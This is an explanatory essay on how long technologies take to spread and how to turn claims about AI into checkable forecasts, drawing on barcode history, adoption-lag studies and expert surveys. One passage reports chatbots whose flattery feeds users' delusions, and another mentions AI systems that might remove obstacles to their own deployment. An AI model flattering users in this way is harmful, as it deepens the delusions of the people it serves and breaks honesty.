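# How long new technologies take to change society, and how often predicted catastrophes came true: base rates for judging claims about AI

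## Capability, adoption and impact: the ideas needed to judge an announcement

New technologies change output, jobs, health and security, but usually some time after they are first shown to work. Economists have studied this delay since the early twentieth century, and people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on their work. Forecasters also draw on the record of past warnings, because many inventions prompted public predictions of disaster and some of those predictions came true. Both histories are relevant when a company shows that its newest AI system can do something no earlier system could, which now happens routinely. Some commentators respond that everything will now change, and others that people always say this.

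When OpenAI released its model o3 in the spring of 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work), while other observers found the improvement marginal. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe both reactions in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). A year later, the security writer Daniel Miessler addressed readers startled by Anthropic's model Mythos. In *Mythos is Just the New Normal* (2026), he told them it was "just the next thing". He disputed the surprise, not the model's importance, and expected more jumps like it, some of them large.

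### Whether and when

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argues that the whole debate rests on whether artificial intelligence is normal. That question combines two others that need separate answers. The first is whether the announced effect will happen at all, and how large it will be. The second is when it will happen, if it does.

Arvind Narayanan expects AI to transform society on the scale of electricity, but over decades. Yascha Mounk, a political scientist who interviewed him in 2026 for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, agreed with him about the speed but was not yet sure that they agreed about the scale. Mounk also recalled a meeting in 2017 at which a man who is now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.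 They were not, which shows that the date was wrong but gives very little evidence about whether robots will ever build skyscrapers.

A short formula keeps the two questions apart:

P(effect by a given date) = P(effect ever comes) × P(delay is short enough, if it comes)

Suppose a forecaster thinks an effect has a 60% chance of ever arriving and, if it does arrive, a 10% chance of arriving within two years. The chance of seeing it within two years is then 6%. (These numbers are invented.) The same forecaster can sound alarmed or complacent, depending on whether someone quotes the 60% or the 6%. If two years pass without the effect, the chance that it will ever arrive should fall only to about 57%, because two quiet years were likely either way. People who treat those two years as a refutation are usually making a mistake about the delay. But someone who only ever says "not yet" can never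 be proved wrong, which is a reason to insist on a date.

### Four stages and a barcode

Much of the delay comes from the number of separate steps involved. The Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy* describes the three stages identified by the economist Joseph Schumpeter: invention produces new ideas, innovation turns them into products that can be sold, and diffusion spreads them among potential users. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion in two, because trying a tool is very different from rebuilding an organisation around it. The four stages are then invention, product, early use and adaptation.

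The barcode went through all of these stages. Norman Woodland, then a student in Philadelphia, developed the concept in 1949 from movie soundtracks and elements of Morse code, and obtained a US patent in 1952. At this stage the principle existed, but there was little for a shop to buy. Merchants were slow to adopt it, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Barcode*.

Turning the barcode into a product took both a scanner and a standard product code. The grocery chain Stop & Shop tested a scanner with the manufacturer Sylvania, and RCA approached another chain, Kroger, about a laser scanner and a symbol shaped like a bull's-eye. But the trade lacked a standard code, the Richmond Fed explains. CNN (2023) reports that the industry approved one on 3 April 1973, a version that the engineer George Laurer had created at IBM.

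Early use of the bar code began on 26 June 1974, when a Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned a ten-pack of chewing gum, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The History of the Bar Code*. Adoption was difficult at first because shops gained little from scanners while few goods carried codes, and manufacturers gained little from printing codes while few shops had scanners. In *Upstream, Downstream* (2020), the economists Emek Basker and Timothy Simcoe found evidence of this mutual dependence, which economists call a network effect, in the way the code spread between 1975 and 1992.

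Firms adapted by using the codes in warehousing, delivery, stock control and re-ordering, out of shoppers' sight. Basker and Simcoe compared manufacturers that adopted the code with similar ones that had not, and found that the adopters afterwards grew larger and registered more trademarks. Imports also took a bigger share of the market in industries where domestic firms used the code. Basker and Simcoe conclude cautiously that barcodes "and related technologies" helped to stimulate product variety and international supply chains, and it would be hard to credit barcodes alone. Still, a device for speeding up the checkout seems to have helped reorganise international trade, which no one expected, according to the headline of Clemson University's *Happy 50th birthday to the UPC barcode*.

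Narayanan and Kapoor applied this chain to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They don't claim to have invented the chain, which comes from the older theory of how innovations spread, and they name the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as a more recent influence. A reader can accept the four stages without accepting their thesis that AI will spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. Narayanan's talk for a World Bank conference, in *AI as Normal Technology*, matched each stage with an AI example and the kind of evidence that would show progress there.

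| Stage | The barcode | Narayanan's AI example | His measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Woodland's idea and patent | Large language models | Benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) |
| Product | Scanner plus standard code | A code editor with AI built in | Uplift studies (how much better people work with the tool) |
| Early use | The first checkouts | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys |
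| Adaptation | Reorganised supply chains | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators |

The last column is the useful one for judging an announcement. Most announcements use a benchmark result, which is evidence about invention, to support a prediction about jobs or security, which belongs at the bottom of the table. The prediction is sometimes right, but it also depends on the rows in between, so it is fair to ask what evidence there is for those.

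Two mistakes lead people to overlook those middle rows. The first is to treat availability as use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long or for what. The second is to assume that adoption is complete once someone decides to adopt. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in companies, draws on the sociologist Everett Rogers, who divided adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. By the paper's account of his theory, most failures come during the last two stages. It also cites research in which a better technology in an unprepared organisation does worse than an inferior one in an organisation that was ready for it.

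Software engineering supports the distinction between capability and impact, but it also raises the main doubt about it. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan says that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before. He explains that writing code was only about a third of the job. Another third is deciding what to build, and the rest is checking, delivering and answering for the result. He says these other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved. Mounk replies that this may describe only the present stage of the technology. He suggests that AI systems may learn to do the deciding and checking too, and that new companies may organise themselves around AI from the start, without old habits to undo. Both men would expect roughly the employment figures we see today, so those figures can't settle the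 disagreement.

### Milestones and lags

A *capability milestone* is a dated, public demonstration that a technology can do something it could not do before. Helen Toner (2026), a researcher on AI policy, says that "AGI" has become nearly useless as a name for such a milestone. She advises anyone who predicts a great change to name the exact milestone that will trigger it and explain why. One of her candidates is fully automated AI research, which is much easier to argue about than "AGI".

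*Societal impact* is a measurable change in output, jobs, health, security or daily life across a whole population. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology among the people and organisations that could use it. It includes both early use and adaptation, though Narayanan sometimes uses the word only for early use. People often confuse two delays. The *adoption lag* is the time from a technology's invention to its use in a given country. The *impact lag* is the time from a capability milestone to a stated level of societal impact.

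The barcode shows how much an adoption lag depends on the starting date. The American lag was 25 years from Woodland's idea to the scanning of the gum in Ohio, or 22 years counting from the patent. *Upstream, Downstream* (Simcoe and Basker, 2017), a short account of the same research, dates the barcode's first appearance to 1969, which would cut the lag to five years. All three starting dates are reasonable, but they mark different events, so an argument about whether a technology was "fast" can turn out to be an argument about which event to count from.

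The end of the impact lag is also hard to date. The lag cannot be measured until somebody states what level of impact counts, such as one shop in Troy, half of all groceries, or a visible change in imports. Researchers may also be unable to measure an effect until long after it occurs. Narayanan says that research took well over a decade to catch up with social media's massive effects on society. A long measured lag can therefore reflect slow measurement as well as slow change.

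Two more terms help explain why some lags are long. A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use in most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. *Complementary investment* means the new buildings, skills, rules and ways of working that a technology needs before it produces benefits. For the barcode, this included getting companies to agree on a shared product code, which required no advance in optics.

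### When one user is enough

The benefits of a new technology, such as higher growth or wages, usually depend on many people or firms adopting it. A tool that doubles the output of a hundred firms will not show up in a country's productivity figures. But one person with a working tool and a bad intention may be enough to cause harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people gain access to a tool, and that each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of using it to do serious damage. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. In a large economy, 100,000 users would barely count as early adoption. Estimating the delay before such harm from productivity statistics would give a figure that is far too long, because the harm can happen before offices reorganise. Defence may take longer if it requires thousands of organisations to adopt new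 procedures.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with part of this. They argue in their guide that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it, which leaves many points at which somebody can intervene. *AGI is not a milestone* supports this by distinguishing capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with the atomic bomb, which had unmistakably worked and had an immediate effect on the world.

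The distinction is sound, but it applies better to a system that acts by itself than to a malicious user. People can withhold the access such a system would need, whereas a malicious user supplies both the access and the intention. He may still lack skill, materials or an undefended target, but he faces fewer obstacles, and overcoming them doesn't require the cooperation of a whole industry.

Some harms do need many users. The guide mentions AI companions, and chatbots whose flattery feeds their users' delusions, as effects that surprised most observers and came from ordinary, widespread use. Such harms should grow as the technology spreads, much as benefits do. Judging any announced effect, good or bad, therefore requires asking how many people must use the technology, and how much their behavior must change, before it occurs.

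### Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster who uses history compares a new case with a set of similar past cases, called the *reference class*. The *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If 40 past announcements resembled a new one and four came true, the base rate is 10%. The same cases also give a spread of delays, so the forecaster can count how many took less than, say, five years.

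An *announced catastrophe* is a public prediction that a named technology will cause severe harm on a large scale. It is a *true warning* if later evidence shows the harm to be real, and a *false alarm* if the harm proves absent or far smaller than stated. For example, conspiracy theorists' fear that the barcode heralded the end times was a false alarm. An *averted harm* is one that did not occur because people acted on the warning, which makes it easy to mistake for a false alarm. An *unwarned disaster* is a severe harm that nobody of note had publicly predicted, so it will be missing from any list of warnings.

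A base rate gives forecasters a starting probability, so they don't begin at 90% because a demonstration was impressive, or at zero because the last three scares came to nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend their own framework for a similar purpose, as a "historically grounded default" against which people can compare more exceptional accounts. But they are wary of numerical probabilities. Their essay describes what they regard as the median outcome without attaching any, and *The newsletter at a glance*, also theirs, lists a 2024 article whose title calls estimates of existential risk from AI "too unreliable to inform policy". That worry applies most strongly to human extinction, which has no past cases to count, and much less to adoption lags, which have many.

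A base rate cannot settle a single case. If nine announcements in ten were empty and the tenth was entirely correct, the base rate would be 10%, but telling which kind a new announcement is would still take evidence about the technology itself. The rate also depends on the reference class, which the person making the estimate has to choose. The barcode is a piece of retail technology, a technology that needs a shared standard, and an invention that frightened some religious people, and each of those classes would give a different rate.

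People often dispute whether AI belongs in the same class as the earlier technologies it is compared with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, records the argument that sufficiently capable systems might adapt themselves to each organisation and remove obstacles to their own deployment. Earlier technologies such as the barcode could not do this, so if the argument is right, past adoption lags are a poor guide. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a weaker objection, suggesting that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't change how long earlier technologies took to be adopted.

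In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the history-based framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He and Kapoor had already conceded in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if such self-improvement arrived.

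## Rewriting an announcement as a claim that can be checked

Nobody can work out a base rate for claims like "this changes everything", because there is no way to tell which of them came true. Before comparing an announcement with past cases, a forecaster has to rewrite it as a claim that could turn out to be false. The rewritten claim needs seven parts: the demonstrated capability, the mechanism by which it will do harm or good, a measure of the effect, a threshold on that measure, a deadline, a probability, and an assumption about how people will respond. Most announcements include only the capability and a hint of the mechanism.

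### From slogan to forecast

Suppose a company demonstrates a model that drafts reports and builds spreadsheets, and a commentator writes, "This changes everything." He explains that office workers will soon give much of their work to such models. He has now said how the change would happen, but his claim still can't be proved wrong, because "much" and "soon" don't specify an amount or a date.

Economists have already estimated a suitable measure, the share of American working hours in which generative AI assists people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts to forecast that share for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, known as LEAP, and began surveying it in June 2025. The median expert expected 18% and gave a 75% chance that the share would reach at least 9%. The commentator could therefore give a 50% chance of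 reaching at least 18%, or a 75% chance of reaching at least 9%. Both forecasts describe the same beliefs, so the threshold means little without the probability.

He should be wary of saying that the share will "quadruple". The survey gave panellists a starting figure of 2%, and a rise from 2% to 9% is more than fourfold. But a later version of the underlying research put the starting figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and a rise from the midpoint of 4.1% to 9% is only slightly more than double.

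For the response, the commentator might assume that no national law restricts AI at work. If he states this assumption beforehand and such a law passes, his forecast is void rather than wrong. His claim now reads: "Because models can draft reports and build spreadsheets, workers will hand tasks to them, and by the end of 2030 generative AI will assist at least 18% of US working hours. I give this a 50% chance, assuming that no national law restricts AI at work."

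The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original and covers only use. If the commentator also meant that people would lose their jobs, he needs another claim, with a measure of employment and its own probability. It may take half a dozen such claims to cover what he meant by "everything".

The risk given in a warning can depend heavily on the response assumed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective countermeasures in place, only five stayed above 10%. A headline could use either number without stating the assumption behind it.

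"Catastrophe" needs a threshold too. The MIT study counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. One severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, and the last criterion has no number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people. The two surveys' answers can't be meaningfully averaged because their thresholds are so different.

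### Rees, Pinker and the origin of COVID-19

Martin Rees, a British astrophysicist and former Astronomer Royal, has made both loose and careful predictions. According to Ostertag's *Better Long* (2020), he put the odds of civilisation collapsing in the twenty-first century at 50-50 or worse in his book *Our Final Hour*. Few of the book's first readers will live to the end of the century, and those who do may disagree about what counts as collapse.

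He was much more exact on Long Bets, a website where people stake money on public predictions. He predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event", which had to happen "within a six-month period starting no later than" 31 December 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for a stake of $400, with the winnings going to charity.

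| Part of the claim | What to state | Rees's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What someone has shown, and when | Not in the wording; Rees had in mind biotechnology that small groups can use |
| Mechanism | How the capability produces the effect | A deliberate release, or an accident with the same effect |
| Measure | What to count, and whose count to use | Casualties, using the highest count from three named health bodies |
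| Threshold | How much is enough | One million in a single event within six months |
| Deadline | The last date that counts | A six-month period starting by 31 December 2020 |
| Probability | A number | None |
| Response | What people will do about it | None |

"Casualties" ideally included people who needed hospital treatment, so the threshold was lower than a million deaths. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), a joint account by the two men, gives their reasons. Pinker thought that the odds are against an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before, and that very few people both want to engineer a superbug and know how. Rees, who says he fervently hoped to lose, thought that rare, extreme events dominate the total risk, so years of good news can create false confidence.

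The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) cites 1.8 million deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and says it is already clear that Rees had won. The disease did pass the threshold in time. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise, so the result depended on where the virus came from, which can't be determined from a death count.

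When the bet came due in the first week of January 2021, most experts believed that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men immediately agreed to wait because they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By June they were warning that they might never settle the bet. A friend of both men, writing in The Spectator, expected Rees to pay and thought that this would be the wrong result. More than five years after the deadline, Tabarrok (2026) still called a laboratory origin "plausible, though unproven" in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*.

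Rees had specified the number and the date carefully, but the mechanism caused trouble. Even better evidence might not have settled the bet. Rees defined a bioerror as something that has the effect of a terror attack but arises from inadvertence. People could still argue about whether that includes a scientist catching the virus from a bat while collecting samples, if the virus never entered a laboratory. He and Pinker could have named a judge in advance, or agreed that the bet would lapse if the cause was still in dispute after five years.

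Other people have avoided the problem by betting on something easier to observe. In *Open Thread 446* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a two-year bet on whether new evidence would lead superforecasters, people who excel in forecasting tournaments, to favour a laboratory origin for the virus. The latest poll showed almost no change, and he won $250,000. The bet was easy to settle because somebody can always run a poll, but it established only what forecasters believed about where the virus came from.

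Another solution is to leave out the cause of the catastrophe. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will return $500, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Colburn has to be paid first because, as *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out, nobody would be left to collect after human extinction. Ignoring interest, the deal favours Colburn only if he puts the chance of the world ending by then at more than 50%. AI is the reason for the bet, but Colburn would also win if an asteroid killed everyone, so a win would not show that he was right about AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks separately about a catastrophe from any source and a catastrophe directly caused by AI.

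### Silver's Technological Richter Scale

Some claims are about everything at once, and no single measure can test them. In his book *On the Edge*, the statistician Nate Silver proposed a Technological Richter Scale, which runs from 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, to 10, a technology that begins a new epoch for the planet. The scale is logarithmic, so each level has about ten times the impact of the one below, and higher levels are correspondingly rarer. An invention that somebody pays for is a 4, and a candidate for technology of the year, such as the Post-it note or the video recorder, is a 6.

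Placing a technology on the scale requires judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, finds the scale highly useful but disagrees with several of Silver's placements, especially ranking the blockchain above the microwave oven. People may likewise disagree in 2040 about where AI belongs. The scale also doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so Silver puts nuclear weapons on level 9 along with the printing press.

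LEAP used the scale in its first survey, in the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Both times it asked how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages from the second survey. The bottom row below is calculated from them by subtraction.

| Level | Silver's examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
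|---|---|---|---|
| 10, technology of the epoch | AI taking humanity's dominant place | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Fire, agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 8, technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or below | Credit cards, social media | 30% | 34.5% |

Experts gave level 9 or above a 32% chance in 2025 and a 35% chance in 2026. Comparing the same people is more reliable, since a panel's membership can change. Among experts who answered both surveys, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. Across everyone who answered both surveys, most people's answers moved by a level or less, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that, so the rise in the average is real but modest.

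The mean of 8.06, roughly the level of electricity, understates the expected impact of AI because Silver's scale is logarithmic. If level 8 counts as one unit of impact, level 9 as ten and level 10 as a hundred, the experts' probabilities give an expected impact of nearly 14 units. About four fifths of that comes from the 11% probability on level 10. The scale has no actual unit, so the total shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows why the whole distribution is worth reporting, and not just the average.

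### A share of the panel is not a probability

When an effect has no agreed measure, a panel of experts can judge whether it has occurred. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, wanted forecasts of whether AI would accelerate its own development. It asked whether growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) would become three times as fast by 2029, as judged by a hypothetical panel comparing the economic value of models. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

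LEAP tried something similar with its own members. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match. Murphy and colleagues first misreported the answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the panellists had been asked to predict a share of votes, and expecting a party to win 23% of the vote is very different from giving it a 23% chance of winning.

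To see why the two differ, let *p* be the probability that progress really is rapid. The expected share of panellists who choose "rapid" is then:

expected share = *p* × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 − *p*) × (share if it is not)

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each predict what share of the panel will choose "rapid". Anna gives rapid progress a 25% chance and trusts the panel, expecting 90% of it to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% if it isn't. Her expected share is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%. Ben gives rapid progress only a 10% chance but trusts the panel less, expecting 75% to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 25% if it isn't. His expected share is also 30%, so nobody could work out how likely either expert thinks rapid progress is from the answers alone.

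Readers noticed the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report. It now describes the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't fix the data, because some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, and at least one later said that he had.

The institute sensibly asked about the panel, because people in 2030 may dispute which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. It could have kept that advantage by asking about an event that either happens or doesn't, such as more than half the panel choosing "rapid", and how probable that was. Its 2026 survey did this for artificial general intelligence, asking how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer from experts was 80%.

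### Common faults

The easiest way to keep a prediction from being proved wrong is to give it no deadline. Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s and Robert Metcalfe's forecast that the internet would collapse in 1996 are easy to judge because both men gave dates. Dates also make it possible to tell when a forecast was too cautious. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI systems outpaced most of the panel's near-term expectations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that most were too slow.

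A threshold can shift without anyone intending it. The main text of *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead requires the system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. A system could meet one definition years before the other, and two people citing the same survey could then disagree about whether its forecast had come true.

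People also redefine the harm once they know what happened. Someone who predicted mass unemployment might point to the evidence, which Murphy and colleagues mention, that companies are hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. That could be a serious harm, but it isn't the one he predicted, and the same paper describes the overall effects on employment as still small. He can make a new claim about beginners, with its own threshold and date, but the old claim still counts as a miss if its deadline passes without mass unemployment.

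## Measuring how long past technologies took to spread

A forecaster who has set a threshold and a deadline can check how long earlier technologies took to reach similar thresholds. As with the barcode, the answer depends on the dates the forecaster chooses, and for the internet it can be anywhere from 1 to 32 years.

Engineers in California sent the first message over the network that became the internet in October 1969. The network switched to its present communication rules in 1983. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, and in 1995 the US government left the main long-distance lines to commercial providers. Mass access has no exact start date, but 1995 is a reasonable choice. Census Bureau surveys found the internet in 42% of American homes in 2000 and in just over half in 2001. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) cites research that attributes a surge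 in American productivity in the second half of the 1990s to information technology, driven largely by the internet. The table takes 1996 as the first year of that surge.

| Counting from | Years to half of US households (2001) | Years to a visible effect on output (about 1996) |
|---|---|---|
| First network link, 1969 | 32 | 27 |
| Present communication rules, 1983 | 18 | 13 |
| Public web, 1991 | 10 | 5 |
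| Mass access, 1995 | 6 | 1 |

The fairest starting point is the event that most resembles the new announcement. A laboratory prototype is closer to the 1969 link, and a finished product that anyone can buy is closer to the 1995 opening.

The last column is less reliable than the one before it, because computers that had nothing to do with the internet also contributed to the surge. Surprisingly, the effect on output came before half of households were online, presumably because the users who mattered for productivity were firms. A forecaster who assumed that widespread household use had to come first would have predicted too late a date for the economic effect.

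### Three averages of about forty years

Economists have measured adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, for many technologies at once. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years. The newest study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), from the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization, added mobile networks, wind and solar power and electric cars. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

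These figures agree closely, but all three teams used much the same historical data and closely related methods, so their estimates would probably share any mistake.

Nobody recorded when most technologies first reached most countries, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date from the shape of the later spread. For example, they plot the number of telephone lines in a country relative to the size of its economy, on a logarithmic scale. The curve climbs steeply at first and then bends towards a straight line. Curves for different countries have roughly the same shape, but a curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country uses less of it. The bend is sharpest just after arrival. So if two otherwise similar countries have telephones in 1950 and one country's curve is still bending sharply, that country must have started more recently. This method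 works even when the records begin some years after the first telephone, as long as they cover part of the bend.

Data on how a technology spread often don't yield a usable estimate. Comin and Mestieri had data on 1,841 pairs of a technology and a country, but could use their estimates for only 65% of them. The other estimates were too imprecise or put adoption well before the technology was invented. Fink and colleagues kept 57% of their 2,233 pairs. For second-generation (2G) mobile networks, they kept only 23 of 110 countries.

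The average of 41 years is also a poor guide to the country where a technology first takes hold. Only 17 of the 139 countries in the WIPO data are advanced economies, so the average is closer to the time a technology took to arrive in a typical country, including poor ones that waited more than a century for steamships. The next table, from the estimates by Fink and colleagues, shows the gap between early and late countries. One country in ten had a lag at or below the "early" figure, and one in ten had a lag at or above the "late" one.

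| Technology | Invention date used | Early countries | Mean lag in years | Late countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 32 | 119 | 180 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 9 | 51 | 91 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 1 | 51 | 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 19 | 49 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 12 | 39 | 66 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 6 | 28 | 53 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 39 | 56 | 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
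| Internet | 1983 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The telephone's mean lag was 51 years, yet the quickest countries had it almost at once. Anyone who used the mean to predict when telephones would matter in the United States would have been wrong by decades. (The negative lag for 4G is an error of estimation small enough for Fink and colleagues to tolerate.)

The internet's mean lag of six years is just as easy to misread. It is counted from 1983, so the average arrival was in 1989, two years before the public could use the web, and meant a connection for a few specialists. If Fink and colleagues had counted from the 1969 link, the same arrivals would have given a mean lag of 20 years.

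### How much the lags have fallen

Newer technologies have reached countries much sooner after their invention. Fink and colleagues found that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented, or 67% over a century. On their fitted line, a technology invented in 1820 took about 77 years to reach a typical country, and one invented in 1920 took about 26.

Most of that fall came from poorer countries catching up. Among advanced economies alone, the typical lag fell from about 39 years to about 20 over the same century. In those economies, the invention date explains only a fifth of the variation in lags (measured in logarithms), so it is a poor predictor for any one technology. Solar power, for example, was invented much later than the telegraph but took longer to arrive. In a draft of their study, Comin and Hobijn (2008) noted that adoption had been speeding up throughout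 the two centuries in their data, so the trend began before computers.

The evidence for a further, sharper acceleration since 1990 is weaker. Fink and colleagues report that lags for technologies invented after 1990 fall by 5.7% a year, but the only such technologies in their data are three generations of mobile network. Each generation could reuse some of the masts, companies and customers of the one before. There are only 12 observations from advanced economies. Their abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies after 2000, but their table gives seven years for 3G and two for 4G, the only two technologies in that group.

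The very short lags estimated for recent technologies may also partly reflect when the records began, which would make them less impressive than they look. The records begin in 2000 for 2G, 2007 for 3G, 2012 for 4G and 2010 for electric cars. Adding each technology's mean lag to its invention date gives average arrivals in 1999, 2008, 2011 and 2010, all within a year of the start of its records. Statisticians may instead have begun counting when the technologies arrived.

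### Arrival and intensity of use

Economists measure *intensity of use*, meaning how much of a technology a country uses after adopting it. This distinguishes a country with one telephone exchange from a country with a telephone in every kitchen, although both have adopted the telephone.

For ten technologies in 185 countries, Comin and colleagues measured how long ago the United States had last used as much per person. Uruguay's electricity production in 1990 matched the American level of 1949, a lag of 41 years, and Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989. The economist David Weil had argued that technology lags must be much smaller than income lags. If technology alone explained why India was poorer than the United States, Indians would be using the American technology of a century earlier, but they had computers and mobile phones.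 Comin and colleagues replied that it also matters how many they had. Some countries that had electricity in 1970 were still more than fifty years behind the United States, with too little to keep one 60-watt bulb lit for each inhabitant.

Over most of the past two centuries, new technologies reached poor countries with less and less delay, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used those technologies grew. In an early draft of their study of 25 technologies, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) compared steam and motor ships in Britain and Indonesia with personal computers in the United States and Vietnam. Indonesia adopted the ships 131 years after Britain, while Vietnam adopted computers only 11 years after the United States. Yet the gap in intensity, relative to the size of each economy, was a factor of about five for computers and two and a half for ships (1.6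 and 0.9 on a logarithmic scale). In the finished study, Comin and Mestieri put average intensity outside the West at 47% of the Western level and found a larger gap for recent inventions than for old ones.

Fink and colleagues think this has begun to reverse. They estimate that developing economies use 2G at 110% of the intensity of advanced economies, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%. However, the underlying data count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they have a phone, so they are better evidence about coverage than about use.

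Newspaper accounts of record-breaking speed are usually about how soon a technology reaches a country. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while generative AI took days. This is a real change in how quickly technologies become available, rather than in how quickly people use them.

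### From invention to wide use in a leading country

Studies that follow a technology within a country that adopted it early are more relevant to claims about American offices or British hospitals. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) took this approach with 13 technologies, including the car, the cash machine, the video recorder, nuclear power and the LED light. They mostly chose one early market for each, such as Denmark for wind power, but used worldwide figures for flat-screen televisions and lithium-ion batteries. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of the invention until the number in use reached 20% of its eventual peak.

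The median time from invention to wide use was 32 years. The liquid-crystal television was the quickest, at 20 years, and the car the slowest, at 69. Electricity generation technologies had a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for consumer products and other devices that use energy. The delay could come before or after a technology went on sale. Solar power took 37 years to get from the laboratory to the market, while the video recorder took only eight years to go from first sale to wide use. Combined-cycle gas turbines spread through Britain in five years, after a 15-year moratorium on gas-fired power stations.

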